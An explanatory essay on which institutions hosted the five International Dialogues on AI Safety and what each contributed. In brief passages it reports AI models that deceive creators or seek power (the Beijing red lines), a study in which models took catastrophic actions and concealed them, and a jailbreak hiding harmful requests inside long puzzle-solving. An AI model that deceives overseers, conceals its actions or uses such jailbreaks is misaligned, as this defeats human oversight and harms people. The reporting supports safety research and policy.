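# Host institutions of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

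## The dialogues and what a host provides

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings where AI scientists from China and Western countries discuss extreme risks from AI, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. At each meeting they agree on a public statement about what governments and companies should do. Five meetings have taken place since October 2023, near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants sign the statements as individuals, so the statements do not bind any government or employer.

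Four scientists convened the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). According to CHAI's press release for the first meeting, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare the way for further cooperation.

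### From FAR.AI to the Safe AI Forum

Four professors can persuade their colleagues to come, but someone else has to raise money, find a venue and plan the schedule. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in the United States, did this for the first meeting, and wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it had "organized and facilitated" the event. It worked with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has run the series since. SAIF began as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, meaning that it worked under FAR.AI's legal and charitable status.

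FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates SAIF's departure to the latter half of 2024, while its profile page *Fynn Heide* says SAIF launched as an independent non-profit in 2025. Both can be right, because according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, an announcement of 1 May 2025, the two teams began transferring SAIF's work once SAIF had its own tax-exempt charity status and had completed the transfer by then. So FAR.AI was still backing SAIF at the time of the Beijing and Venice meetings, and SAIF was independent by the Shanghai meeting. The parting was friendly, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined SAIF's board.

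Some of the money for the later meetings came through the organiser rather than from the hosts. The Packard Foundation, an American philanthropy, lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues on its grant page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

### Four roles under one word

Accounts of the meetings use the word "host" loosely, so it helps to distinguish the roles. A convener calls the meeting and lends a name to it. An organiser plans and runs it. A host institution is another body that the announcements list as host, co-host or partner. The venue is the building, which may not belong to any of them.

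*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (FAR.AI, 2024) says SAIF hosted the Venice meeting "in collaboration with" the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, using the same verb for the organiser and the host institution. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua IIIS, 2026) also gives SAIF both roles, calling it co-host of the London meeting in one paragraph and organiser of the series in another.

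Mistaking the venue for the host could do the most damage in the case of the London dialogue. Participants met at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, but SAIF's co-host was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Saying that the Royal Society hosted the dialogue would credit the academy with a partnership, and perhaps an endorsement, for which there is no evidence. The same mistake is unlikely for the Beijing dialogue, which took place at a luxury hotel.

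Two of the conveners also belonged to host institutions, so the organiser did not have to persuade an unfamiliar institution in either case. Russell's CHAI was a partner at the first meeting, and Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the two partners in Shanghai.

| Meeting | Dates | Venue | Organiser | Host institutions | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford | 18–20 October 2023; statement 31 October | Ditchley Park | FAR.AI | Ditchley Foundation; CHAI | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
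| IDAIS-Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | SAIF, within FAR.AI | Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Red lines that AI development must not cross |
| IDAIS-Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | SAIF, within FAR.AI | Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
| IDAIS-Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Building unknown | SAIF | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and human control over them |
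| IDAIS-London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | SAIF | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The dates of the Oxford meeting are the least certain. IDAIS's website and FAR.AI both list it under 31 October 2023, the day the statement came out, but CHAI's press release of the same day placed the event "earlier this month". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, gives the dates as 18–20 October in a footnote. A single footnote is weak evidence, but it agrees with CHAI's wording.

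In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, mistakenly placed the first meeting at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, instead of Ditchley Park. The mistake is understandable because the names sound alike and the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley the day after the Ditchley statement appeared. It is still odd because Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which had just hosted the third meeting.

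Sources differ by one day on when the Venice dialogue began. FAR.AI's press release gives 6–8 September 2024. IDAIS and the New York Times report reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science* give 5–8 September, as FAR.AI did later. IDAIS also describes a three-day event, so perhaps people arrived on the 5th and started work on the 6th. This is a guess, but it would explain the different dates.

### Track II diplomacy and the four tests of a location

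Diplomats would class these meetings as Track II, in which people from rival countries meet unofficially and speak for themselves, whereas Track I is official negotiation between governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) follows Peter Jones's 2015 handbook in defining Track II as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that aims to help resolve a conflict. A perceived clash of interests counts as a conflict, even without violence. Participants may have close contacts in government, as long as everyone understands that they are not speaking for it. This lets them try out ideas their governments could not yet voice, but they cannot make commitments on their governments' behalf.

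Practitioners use the term Track 1.5 for dialogues between these two types, where officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts. IDAIS is sometimes close to this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts UK government officials among the 24 signatories in Beijing, and a senior official of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority signed in Venice. Guest and colleagues also expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections, on average, than American ones. They thought this would limit what some participants could say and affect how others heard them, but they did not consider it a reason to exclude anyone.

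The three wrote their report as advice to organisers. One of them, Heide, was himself an organiser, serving as press contact for IDAIS-Oxford. He was then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, and later became head of SAIF. The report came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement. It is therefore a fair guide to what SAIF's leadership considered a good location before it chose the next four.

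Its section on location takes over four tests from Jones, who had run Track II events himself.

- Social opportunities. The place should allow shared meals and excursions, so that people get to know each other outside the sessions. Guest and colleagues point to the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear arms control between Soviet and Western scientists, where a busy social programme made room for informal talk.
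- Accessibility. This covers air connections, but also visas. Visa trouble sometimes kept scientists away from Pugwash.
- Comfort. Participants should be well rested and in a good mood, and a pleasant venue also shows them that the organisers appreciate their coming.
- Neutral ground. Neither side should feel that the place gives the other symbolic control. People may then be readier to attend and to speak freely.

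The first three are mostly matters of money and planning, although accessibility also depends on where participants are travelling from. Beijing is easier to reach for Chinese participants than for most of the others, and the opposite is true of Britain. Some participants can join remotely, as Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner based in Canada, did for the Venice meeting.

Neutral ground is harder to provide. Guest and colleagues named Singapore and Switzerland as examples, because each has fairly good relations with both the United States and China. None of the five dialogues took place in either country. Two were in China and three in Britain or Italy, both military allies of the United States. None was in the United States, though FAR.AI and SAIF are both American. The best defence of this record is probably that the series has alternated between Europe and China, so each side has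 done its share of travelling. This is not neutrality as Jones meant it, since some participants are still at home at each meeting, but over several years it may have some of the same benefits.

The four tests come from one practitioner's experience and are not findings, so a dialogue that fails one of them has not necessarily failed. Guest and colleagues warn that the Track II handbooks deal mainly with violent conflict, often between groups inside a single country. Guest and colleagues also acknowledge their own limited experience of AI safety dialogues in particular.

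### Access, authority and the trouble with neutrality

All four tests are about the venue, so a good hotel in Geneva could pass them and the scientists might still talk only to each other. A host institution can also provide access to decision-makers and give the statement authority.

Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come afterwards, when participants talked privately to their own organisations. A well-connected host can help participants reach decision-makers during the dialogue itself. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that on the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and chief executives.

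However, hosts do not arrange all the access that participants get. On 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue, the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton, who signed that dialogue's statement. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes the occasion as a reception for guests of the World AI Conference, a large state-backed event that opened in the city two days later. The meeting is therefore much better evidence of the access available in Shanghai that week than of what the dialogue's two host institutions could arrange.

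A host can also lend a statement authority, which is less tangible. The signatories speak only for themselves, so a statement's authority comes from their personal standing and whatever readers infer from the institutions around them. A host can add its name to the announcement, and its leaders can sign, as the president of the Berggruen Institute did in Venice, though how much authority this adds depends on the reader.

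Both of these make it harder for a host to be neutral. An institution close to a government can bring in its senior officials, but people from the other country will distrust it because of that closeness. Guest and colleagues described BAAI, the partner in Beijing, as a quasi-government organisation funded by the central government and the city. Such a partner may make a statement harder for a Chinese ministry to ignore, but may also give an American senator a reason to dismiss it. Western hosts can have the same problem. In CHAI's press release, the Ditchley Foundation's purpose is the "renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances", which is unlikely to reassure many officials in Beijing. A host with no ties to either government would avoid this distrust, but it would probably lack the contacts to bring officials in.

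Access also brings a risk for participants. Guest and colleagues warned that observers at home may see attendance as dealing with an adversary, and that governments may see it as unauthorised foreign policy. They advised participants to discuss only AI and to make clear that they represent only themselves. A Western professor who gives recommendations to senior Chinese officials is closer to conducting unauthorised foreign policy than one who discusses technical research over dinner.

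The organisers seem to have handled the tension mainly through scheduling. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the scientists worked on their text before they met officials or other policymakers, who therefore had little chance to shape the wording. The separation was not complete, since Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting with the policymakers on the second day and also signed the statement. Scheduling also could not separate the scientists from their hosts in Beijing, where BAAI's current and founding chairmen were among the scientists taking part.

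## Hosts in Europe: Ditchley Park, Venice and London

A charitable foundation hosted IDAIS-Oxford, a think tank hosted IDAIS-Venice and a university research group co-hosted IDAIS-London. None of them had the kind of government backing that BAAI had in Beijing, so they had to rely on their buildings, contacts and reputations.

### The Ditchley Foundation

The philanthropist Sir David Wills founded the Ditchley Foundation in 1958 to support the alliance between the United States and Europe, according to the foundation's *Our History*. The foundation occupies Ditchley Park, a Georgian country house in rural Oxfordshire, and brings politicians, officials and executives there to talk in private. According to Diplomat magazine, it held its first conference in April 1962 and more than 1,000 over the next fifty years, as the subjects widened from transatlantic relations to global problems. Some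 meetings have brought opponents together, including white and black South Africans.

The foundation relies mainly on its investments for income. The Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* records about £1 million in donations for the year of the dialogue, and a legacy of almost £75 million from Catherine Wills, the founder's daughter. James Arroyo was director, and Lord Hill of Oareford chaired the trustees, who included two sitting members of Parliament. Dame Karen Pierce, a former British ambassador to Washington, has been chair since January 2026, according to Open Charities' *The Ditchley Foundation*.

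The donors that year included Microsoft, by then a major investor in OpenAI, and the University of California, Berkeley, the home of CHAI and the only university on the list. The dialogues' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that SAIF takes no funding from corporate AI labs, but that assurance does not cover the hosts. The accounts give no purpose for Berkeley's gift, which may have helped to pay for IDAIS-Oxford or been unrelated to it.

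It is unclear who was in charge of the meeting. FAR.AI described itself as organiser and facilitator, while CHAI listed itself, FAR.AI and Ditchley as partners without ranking them. In its annual report, the Ditchley Foundation said it convened "an international dialogue of global experts, notably from the US and China" that October. The report does not name IDAIS, but the month and the guests match.

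The annual report lists the October dialogue among the Ditchley Foundation's own collaborative events, so Ditchley was a host institution as well as the venue. FAR.AI could in principle have simply rented the house, since the foundation's *Our Home at Ditchley Park* explains that Ditchley also lets it to selected institutions and companies. But the annual report covers those bookings separately, under a trading company.

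The Ditchley Foundation could offer a house designed for this sort of meeting. Builders had finished the last of the main house's 23 bedrooms that July, enough for everyone who signed the statement. The foundation's programme for a 2025 conference, *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), gives an idea of the routine: sessions in the library, smaller working groups, almost an hour for coffee and a walk in the grounds, and dinner together both evenings. This closely matches Guest and colleagues' advice on social opportunities.

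CHAI, which has affiliates at other universities and works on making AI systems provably beneficial, provided a convener, Russell, and published the press release and the statement in both languages. No account describes any other contribution. But FAR.AI was only about a year old and must have been little known to senior scientists in Beijing, so the involvement of an established Berkeley centre probably made the invitation easier to accept.

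### The Ditchley Rule and a signed statement

The Ditchley Foundation has its own confidentiality rule. Participants speak in a personal capacity, and afterwards they may use the substance of what they heard but may not tell any outsider "who it was that said it". The rule applies at dinner and on walks as well as in the formal sessions, and also to the foundation's own write-ups. The Ditchley Foundation's *September conference* (2025) has a shorter version of the rule.

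The Ditchley Rule keeps secret only who said what, while the better-known Chatham House Rule also forbids revealing who else was in the room. The Ditchley Rule suits a meeting that ends in a signed text, because the signatories have to be named. Guest and colleagues had thought that keeping attendance secret would help some people to come and speak freely but might make the dialogue less credible, so they suggested announcing only some of the names. IDAIS-Oxford came close to this, perhaps unintentionally. It published a list of signatories but not of participants, so anyone who came and declined to sign could stay anonymous.

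A confidential discussion and a public statement are compatible because they cover different things. Yao and Russell both publicly called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but outsiders cannot find out who proposed a third, who thought it too much, or which sentences the group dropped because one side could not sign them. The Rule is meant to let participants disagree freely, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing how much real agreement lies behind the text.

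The press release attributes some remarks, including Russell's statement that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Russell and the other conveners presumably approved their own quotations, which would fit the spirit of the Rule.

All this assumes that the Rule applied. It very likely did, since the foundation describes it as the basis for its discussions, but this is an inference from general practice. The wording dates from 2025, and neither CHAI nor FAR.AI mentioned the Rule in 2023.

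### Two weeks before Bletchley

If the International Telecommunication Union's dates are right, the scientists left Ditchley twelve days before the Bletchley summit, which took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The timing was deliberate, at least for the host, the Ditchley Foundation, which lists preparation for the summit as one of the dialogue's purposes.

The scientists' statement came out on the eve of the summit, surely too late to change the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed there. It could still give delegates and journalists an example of Chinese and Western scientists agreeing on the dangers. The private discussions could have reached governments sooner. The foundation says it passes on conclusions from its events to ministers, civil servants and journalists, sometimes in direct briefings, but there is no record that it did so for this event.

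China's conduct at the summit matched what the scientists wanted. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reports that Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, told the opening session that AI should remain under human control. China then signed the declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. Ditchley doesn't deserve credit for this, because Wu was repeating government policy. President Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, apparently the day the dialogue began, and it already included the demand for human control.

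Bengio is the clearest personal link between the two events. On the summit's second day, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that Britain had commissioned him to lead an international scientific report on advanced AI. Again, this need not have resulted from the dialogue, since Bengio had already won a Turing Award and was advising the United Nations on science.

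There is no record of serving British officials joining the scientists at Ditchley Park. The signatories closest to government were Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence, and Karine Perset of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The press release lists Perset without an employer. The access Ditchley offered was therefore indirect and depended on a summit that someone else was running.

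### A host for allies

On paper Ditchley was a strange place to invite Chinese scientists, and not only because of its commitment to democratic alliances. Its founding articles speak of the common benefit of British subjects and American citizens, and its calendar for 2023 makes the problem plainer:

- In April it worked with the US National Security Council on an event about capital controls on investment in Chinese technology.
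- In July the director of the CIA, William Burns, gave its annual lecture and spoke about competition with "a rising and ambitious China".
- In September it held a conference on whether "authoritarian alliances" were producing an alternative world order.

The dialogue followed in October. The Ditchley Foundation's annual report mentions it in the sentence just before the one on the National Security Council event. It is hard to see how a venue with that connection could pass Jones's test of neutral ground.

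Yet senior Chinese scientists took part. Besides Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the signatories included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of BAAI. One likely reason is that, for Chinese colleagues, the invitation came mainly from the conveners Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both eminent figures at Tsinghua, and only secondarily from an English foundation. Another is that the Chinese government was about to send a vice-minister to discuss the same subject an hour or two away, which must have made the trip easier to justify.

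Their attendance is only weak evidence that Ditchley seemed neutral, because scientists who objected to the host could have stayed at home, and nobody has published a list of those who declined. Several of those who came had long experience of Western institutions. HongJiang Zhang, for instance, is a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering. The meeting does show that a partisan host need not prevent a dialogue, provided that the people issuing the invitations have enough standing on both sides.

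### The Berggruen Institute in Venice

The Berggruen Institute is based in Los Angeles. The investor Nicolas Berggruen founded it with the journalist Nathan Gardels and has provided much of its money. Dawn Nakagawa was its president at the time of the dialogue. Its European base is the Casa dei Tre Oci, a house on the Venetian island of Giudecca, so the host provided its own building, as at Ditchley.

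The Berggruen Institute had a better claim than Ditchley to be a friendly host for Chinese guests. It set up a research centre with Peking University in 2018. In 2020 its magazine, Noema, published an article by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired American general, on how the United States and China could reduce the risks of AI. Fu signed the Venice statement, and she has the clearest earlier tie to the institute of any guest. But she had also signed the Beijing statement six months before, so her invitation may well have come through the dialogues rather than through Berggruen.

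According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the scientists spent the first day of the programme discussing early warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, describes the task as finding ways to enforce the red lines from Beijing. These discussions produced the consensus statement. On the second day, the scientists were joined by a group of policymakers, Mary Robinson (the former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights) and other experts. The scientists presented the statement to them, and everyone discussed how to get the international community to act on it.

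This was more access than anyone recorded at Ditchley, though it is difficult to say how much. FAR.AI wrote of "former heads of state" in the plural, but neither account names any apart from Robinson, and neither identifies the policymakers. The list of signatories gives some idea of the company:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court
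- Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the committee that writes European technical standards for AI
- Kwok-Yan Lam, head of Singapore's AI safety institute

Some of them may have been there from the start. They advise governments, write standards or run public institutes, and none was a minister in office. They were quite a suitable audience for this statement because it proposed an international body to coordinate national AI safety authorities, which people like them would be involved in designing.

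Berggruen may have invited them, since the think tank has spent years inviting former leaders to its meetings, but neither account says who invited Robinson or anyone else. The conveners or SAIF could also have invited them through their own contacts.

Berggruen certainly contributed a magazine, in which Gardels compared the dialogues with the Pugwash Conferences and printed all three recommendations in full. His stated reason for printing them was the historic significance of the "first-ever consensus" between scientists of East and West on regulating AI as a global public good.

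That goes too far, because the Ditchley statement, eleven months earlier, had already called AI safety "a global public good" and had asked for mandatory registration of powerful models and independent audits. All four conveners signed it. The Venice statement added details such as the international body and a requirement that developers make a formal safety case for their most advanced systems. Gardels also wrote of the moral weight of "disinterested scientists", although the signatories included Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

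The article is best read as the host's own publicity, and its credits disclose Gardels's position at the institute. The New York Times provided independent coverage, and Portside reprinted the Times report.

### The Royal Society and Oxford

Unlike the two earlier European meetings, IDAIS-London took place at a venue that did not belong to the host institution, so the Royal Society and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative need to be described separately.

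The Royal Society stresses its independence in its *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. An academy draws its standing from the scientists who belong to it, whereas a private foundation depends much more on its founder's purpose and money. An academy also has natural counterparts abroad. The National Academy of Sciences' *Science in the age of AI* (2025) summarises a forum of British and American researchers held in the Royal Society's building in June 2024. The Society's Foreign Secretary, Alison Noble, went to China in 2023, according to *AI, science and the UK–EU relationship at the Royal Society*. Scientists have visited the Royal Society for centuries, so a Chinese professor can explain a visit there more easily at home than a visit to a foundation for the renewal of democratic alliances.

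After the Bletchley summit, the Royal Society joined three other British academies in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, which asked for action on the immediate effects of AI as well as on longer-term concerns about existential risk. In 2026, however, the Royal Society was only the venue for the dialogue.

The Oxford group could offer people who work on the subject all year. Robert Trager directs it, and its staff and students study recurring questions from the dialogues, such as how one country could verify that another is keeping an agreement on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) describes research directly relevant to the London statement, which calls the safeguards inside current models "fragile and routinely bypassed". The initiative's researchers hid harmful requests behind long stretches of harmless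 puzzle-solving, and four leading models failed to refuse between 94 and 100% of the time. The signatories could have learned about this weakness from many other places, but unlike a country house such as Ditchley Park, a host with its own researchers can at least help with the drafting.

By then, Trager had also signed the statements in Beijing and Venice and taken part in the Shanghai dialogue. On 25 July 2025, the last day of that dialogue, the initiative ran a workshop in Shanghai with Tsinghua University, Concordia AI and others on early warning and emergency response for disasters caused by AI. In Oxford, it brought together Chinese, British, European and American legal scholars. A university can build such working relationships over years. Ditchley and Berggruen can also invite people back, but they have fewer specialists to keep a technical project going between meetings.

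It also had good government contacts. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* mentions affiliates in senior posts at the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The initiative organised a closed meeting in New Delhi that India's electronics ministry recognised as an official preliminary to the country's 2026 AI summit. Russell and the Indian government's principal scientific adviser attended. Henry de Zoete, one of the initiative's senior advisers, had advised the British prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit.

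It is therefore surprising that no meeting with officials appears in either Tsinghua account of IDAIS-London. Both Tsinghua AIR and Tsinghua IIIS describe three days in which scientists and governance experts discussed the risks, then wrote and signed a statement. For Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the organisers prominently announced the meetings with officials or policymakers. The scientists in London may not have used their co-host's excellent contacts during the event, but two short news items from a Chinese university are not conclusive, and officials may have preferred a private conversation.

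The omission would matter more in London than it did at Ditchley, because the statement asks so much of governments. It calls on states, particularly the United States and China, to coordinate against AI-enabled attacks, and on governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds for testing models before release. Scientists drafting such proposals need officials to tell them which ones a government would consider.

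The British hosts do not seem to have been the main route to the Chinese participants either, since the organiser, SAIF, had its own relationships in Beijing by the fifth dialogue. According to Tsinghua IIIS, Heide took a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI in March 2026, a month before the meeting, for discussions with Yao and other experts.

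## Hosts in China: Beijing and Shanghai

SAIF held both dialogues in China with Chinese partners, although by 2026 it could arrange its own visits to Tsinghua. The partners were BAAI in Beijing, and the Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai, all of which the Chinese state backs. The organisers reported meetings with senior government officials only for these two dialogues. The hosts may have arranged those meetings, but the evidence is limited.

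### Invitations, permissions and introductions

A Chinese host's work includes paperwork. A foreign academic usually needs a letter of invitation from a person or organisation in China to get a visa for an exchange visit. China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, requires a foreign non-profit with no registered office in the country to hold temporary activities with a Chinese partner, which deals with the authorities. The law makes an exception for exchanges between scientific institutions, so it may not have applied to the dialogues. Nobody has described the paperwork for either meeting, but the Chinese partners probably handled it, since SAIF would have needed a Chinese institution to do so.

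Foreigners find it harder to get introductions to Chinese officials than to get a visa. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that academics in China are often the main channel for policy ideas and frequently advise senior Communist Party leaders. A research institute led by such academics can ask a ministry that already knows them to send someone to a meeting, but a small American non-profit doesn't have that standing.

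The organisers documented the meetings with officials and company heads, but not how they came about. BAAI is the most likely source of the introductions in Beijing, but Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the former diplomat Fu Ying also signed the Beijing statement, and any of them could have approached officials directly.

SAIF has continued to work with local partners for smaller events. According to iGCU's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026), SAIF and iGCU, an institute at Peking University, held a workshop on 3 March 2026 for more than twenty Chinese and American scholars. A week later SAIF ran another workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai. CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) describes it as jointly organised with two university centres. These events show that SAIF finds local partners useful in China, but not that it needs them, since it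 also had partners in Venice and London.

### The Beijing Academy of AI

IDAIS's website names the hotel where the Beijing dialogue took place but no host institution. The main evidence for BAAI's role is FAR.AI's report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, which describes the event as a partnership between BAAI and SAIF. The newsletter of Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, gives the same account in very similar words and may be based on FAR.AI's report. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, adds that BAAI was "closely involved" with the dialogues as a series.

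BAAI is a research institute that uses central and city government funding to build advanced AI models. In 2023 Guest and colleagues counted it among the leading developers of frontier (most capable) models and said the United States arguably had no equivalent. American companies were building such models mainly with private money.

Three of BAAI's leaders signed the Beijing statement. HongJiang Zhang, the founding chairman, had previously run the Chinese software company Kingsoft. Huang Tiejun, the chairman at the time, was also a professor at Peking University, and Wang Zhongyuan was the institute's director. Zhang had also signed the statement at Ditchley Park, so the organisers already had a contact at BAAI.

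The institute was also used to receiving foreign safety researchers, as its annual conference has included a forum on AI safety with speakers such as Russell. IAPS concluded that BAAI had probably contributed more to safety by promoting international cooperation than through its technical research, which suggests it was a suitable host.

By June 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The listing does not forbid talking to BAAI, but Singer and colleagues warned that it could make dealing with the organisation harder. Singapore, by contrast, has worked with BAAI on testing AI systems for weaknesses.

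SAIF returned to China in July 2025 with other partners, and nobody from BAAI signed the statement. The listing may have had nothing to do with this, because a Beijing institute is not the obvious host for a meeting in Shanghai.

### Two days at the Aman Summer Palace

On the first day in Beijing, the scientists presented their research plans and discussed possible regulation. They then agreed on a statement with five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their creators.

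FAR.AI names only one of the officials and chief executives who heard the proposal on the second day, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. It reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but enthusiasm in a private meeting is not a commitment to act. This account comes from the event's organiser and omits the officials' names and ministries, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone with power over AI policy attended.

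The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* described the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement" for the dialogue and its results. "Tacit" seems right, because senior officials in China would be unlikely to spend a day with foreign scientists on a subject their superiors disapproved of, but no ministry is known to have adopted the red lines as a result of the meeting.

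The effect on company attendance is clearer. No one from a Chinese company had signed the Ditchley statement. In Beijing the signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Concordia AI noted that neither Zhang Peng nor Li had previously expressed much concern about the risks of the most advanced systems, and that their signatures did not commit their companies to any safety measures.

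BAAI may have invited the executives, and HongJiang Zhang knew the industry. Zhipu's invitation could also have come through Tsinghua, where its chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a professor. The executives may have attended partly because crossing Beijing was easier than flying to Oxfordshire.

### The two hosts in Shanghai

The Qi Zhi Institute, one of the hosts in Shanghai, had close ties to the dialogues because Yao leads it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* classes the institute as a state-backed laboratory, along with BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All three are founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network formed in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the network's launch in Paris.

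Much of the institute's standing comes from Yao. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and in 2024 President Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. At a Shanghai conference that July, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing.

The institute also researches deception by AI systems, the subject of the Shanghai statement. In March 2025, researchers from the Qi Zhi Institute and elsewhere published *Nuclear Deployed*, a study of how language models behave as agents in simulated emergencies such as wars and pandemics. In 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models, many of the models chose catastrophic actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to conceal them. Models with stronger reasoning were often more prone to this. Xu Wei, a principal investigator at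 the institute and one of the study's senior authors, signed the Shanghai statement four months later.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to BAAI, since it both builds large models and studies their safety. Zhou Bowen, a former chief scientist of IBM's Watson group, became its director in July 2024. *Profile*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, describes him as supporting both artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) and strong safeguards around it. His "45-degree law" holds that safety should improve in step with capability, like a line that rises equally along both axes of a graph.

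The laboratory has done some solid safety work. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating AI models, and created SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. But its main aim is to support the Chinese AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs, and IAPS points out that safety is not its stated purpose.

Accounts differ over how prominent these hosts were. IDAIS says SAIF hosted the event in partnership with the two institutions. Gu's (2025) report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, gives all three the same role and lists the Qi Zhi Institute first. Both versions may be fair, but Huanqiu's would have given Chinese readers the impression of a Chinese event with a foreign co-organiser.

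### The week of the World AI Conference

The dialogue ended the day before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, gave the opening speech. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reported more than 1,200 guests from at least 30 countries and regions at the opening, including 12 winners of major international prizes.

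The timing was surely deliberate. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the conference as a hub for workshops and private policy meetings, because so many experts are in Shanghai at once. Officials and executives were also gathering in the city. Scientists could attend both events on one trip, which may have helped bring Hinton to China, apparently for the first time, though Bengio joined the dialogue remotely.

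IDAIS does not name the officials or technology executives to whom the scientists presented their statement. Several better-documented meetings took place the same week and are easy to attribute to the dialogue by mistake.

| Event | Date in July 2025 | Setting | Known participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation of the statement | Between the 22nd and 25th | IDAIS-Shanghai | The scientists; unnamed officials and executives |
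| Meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary | 24th | City reception for conference guests | Hinton, Yao, Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie |
| Opening speech by Li Qiang | 26th | World AI Conference | More than 1,200 guests |
| Public conversation on stage | 26th | World AI Conference | Hinton and Zhou |
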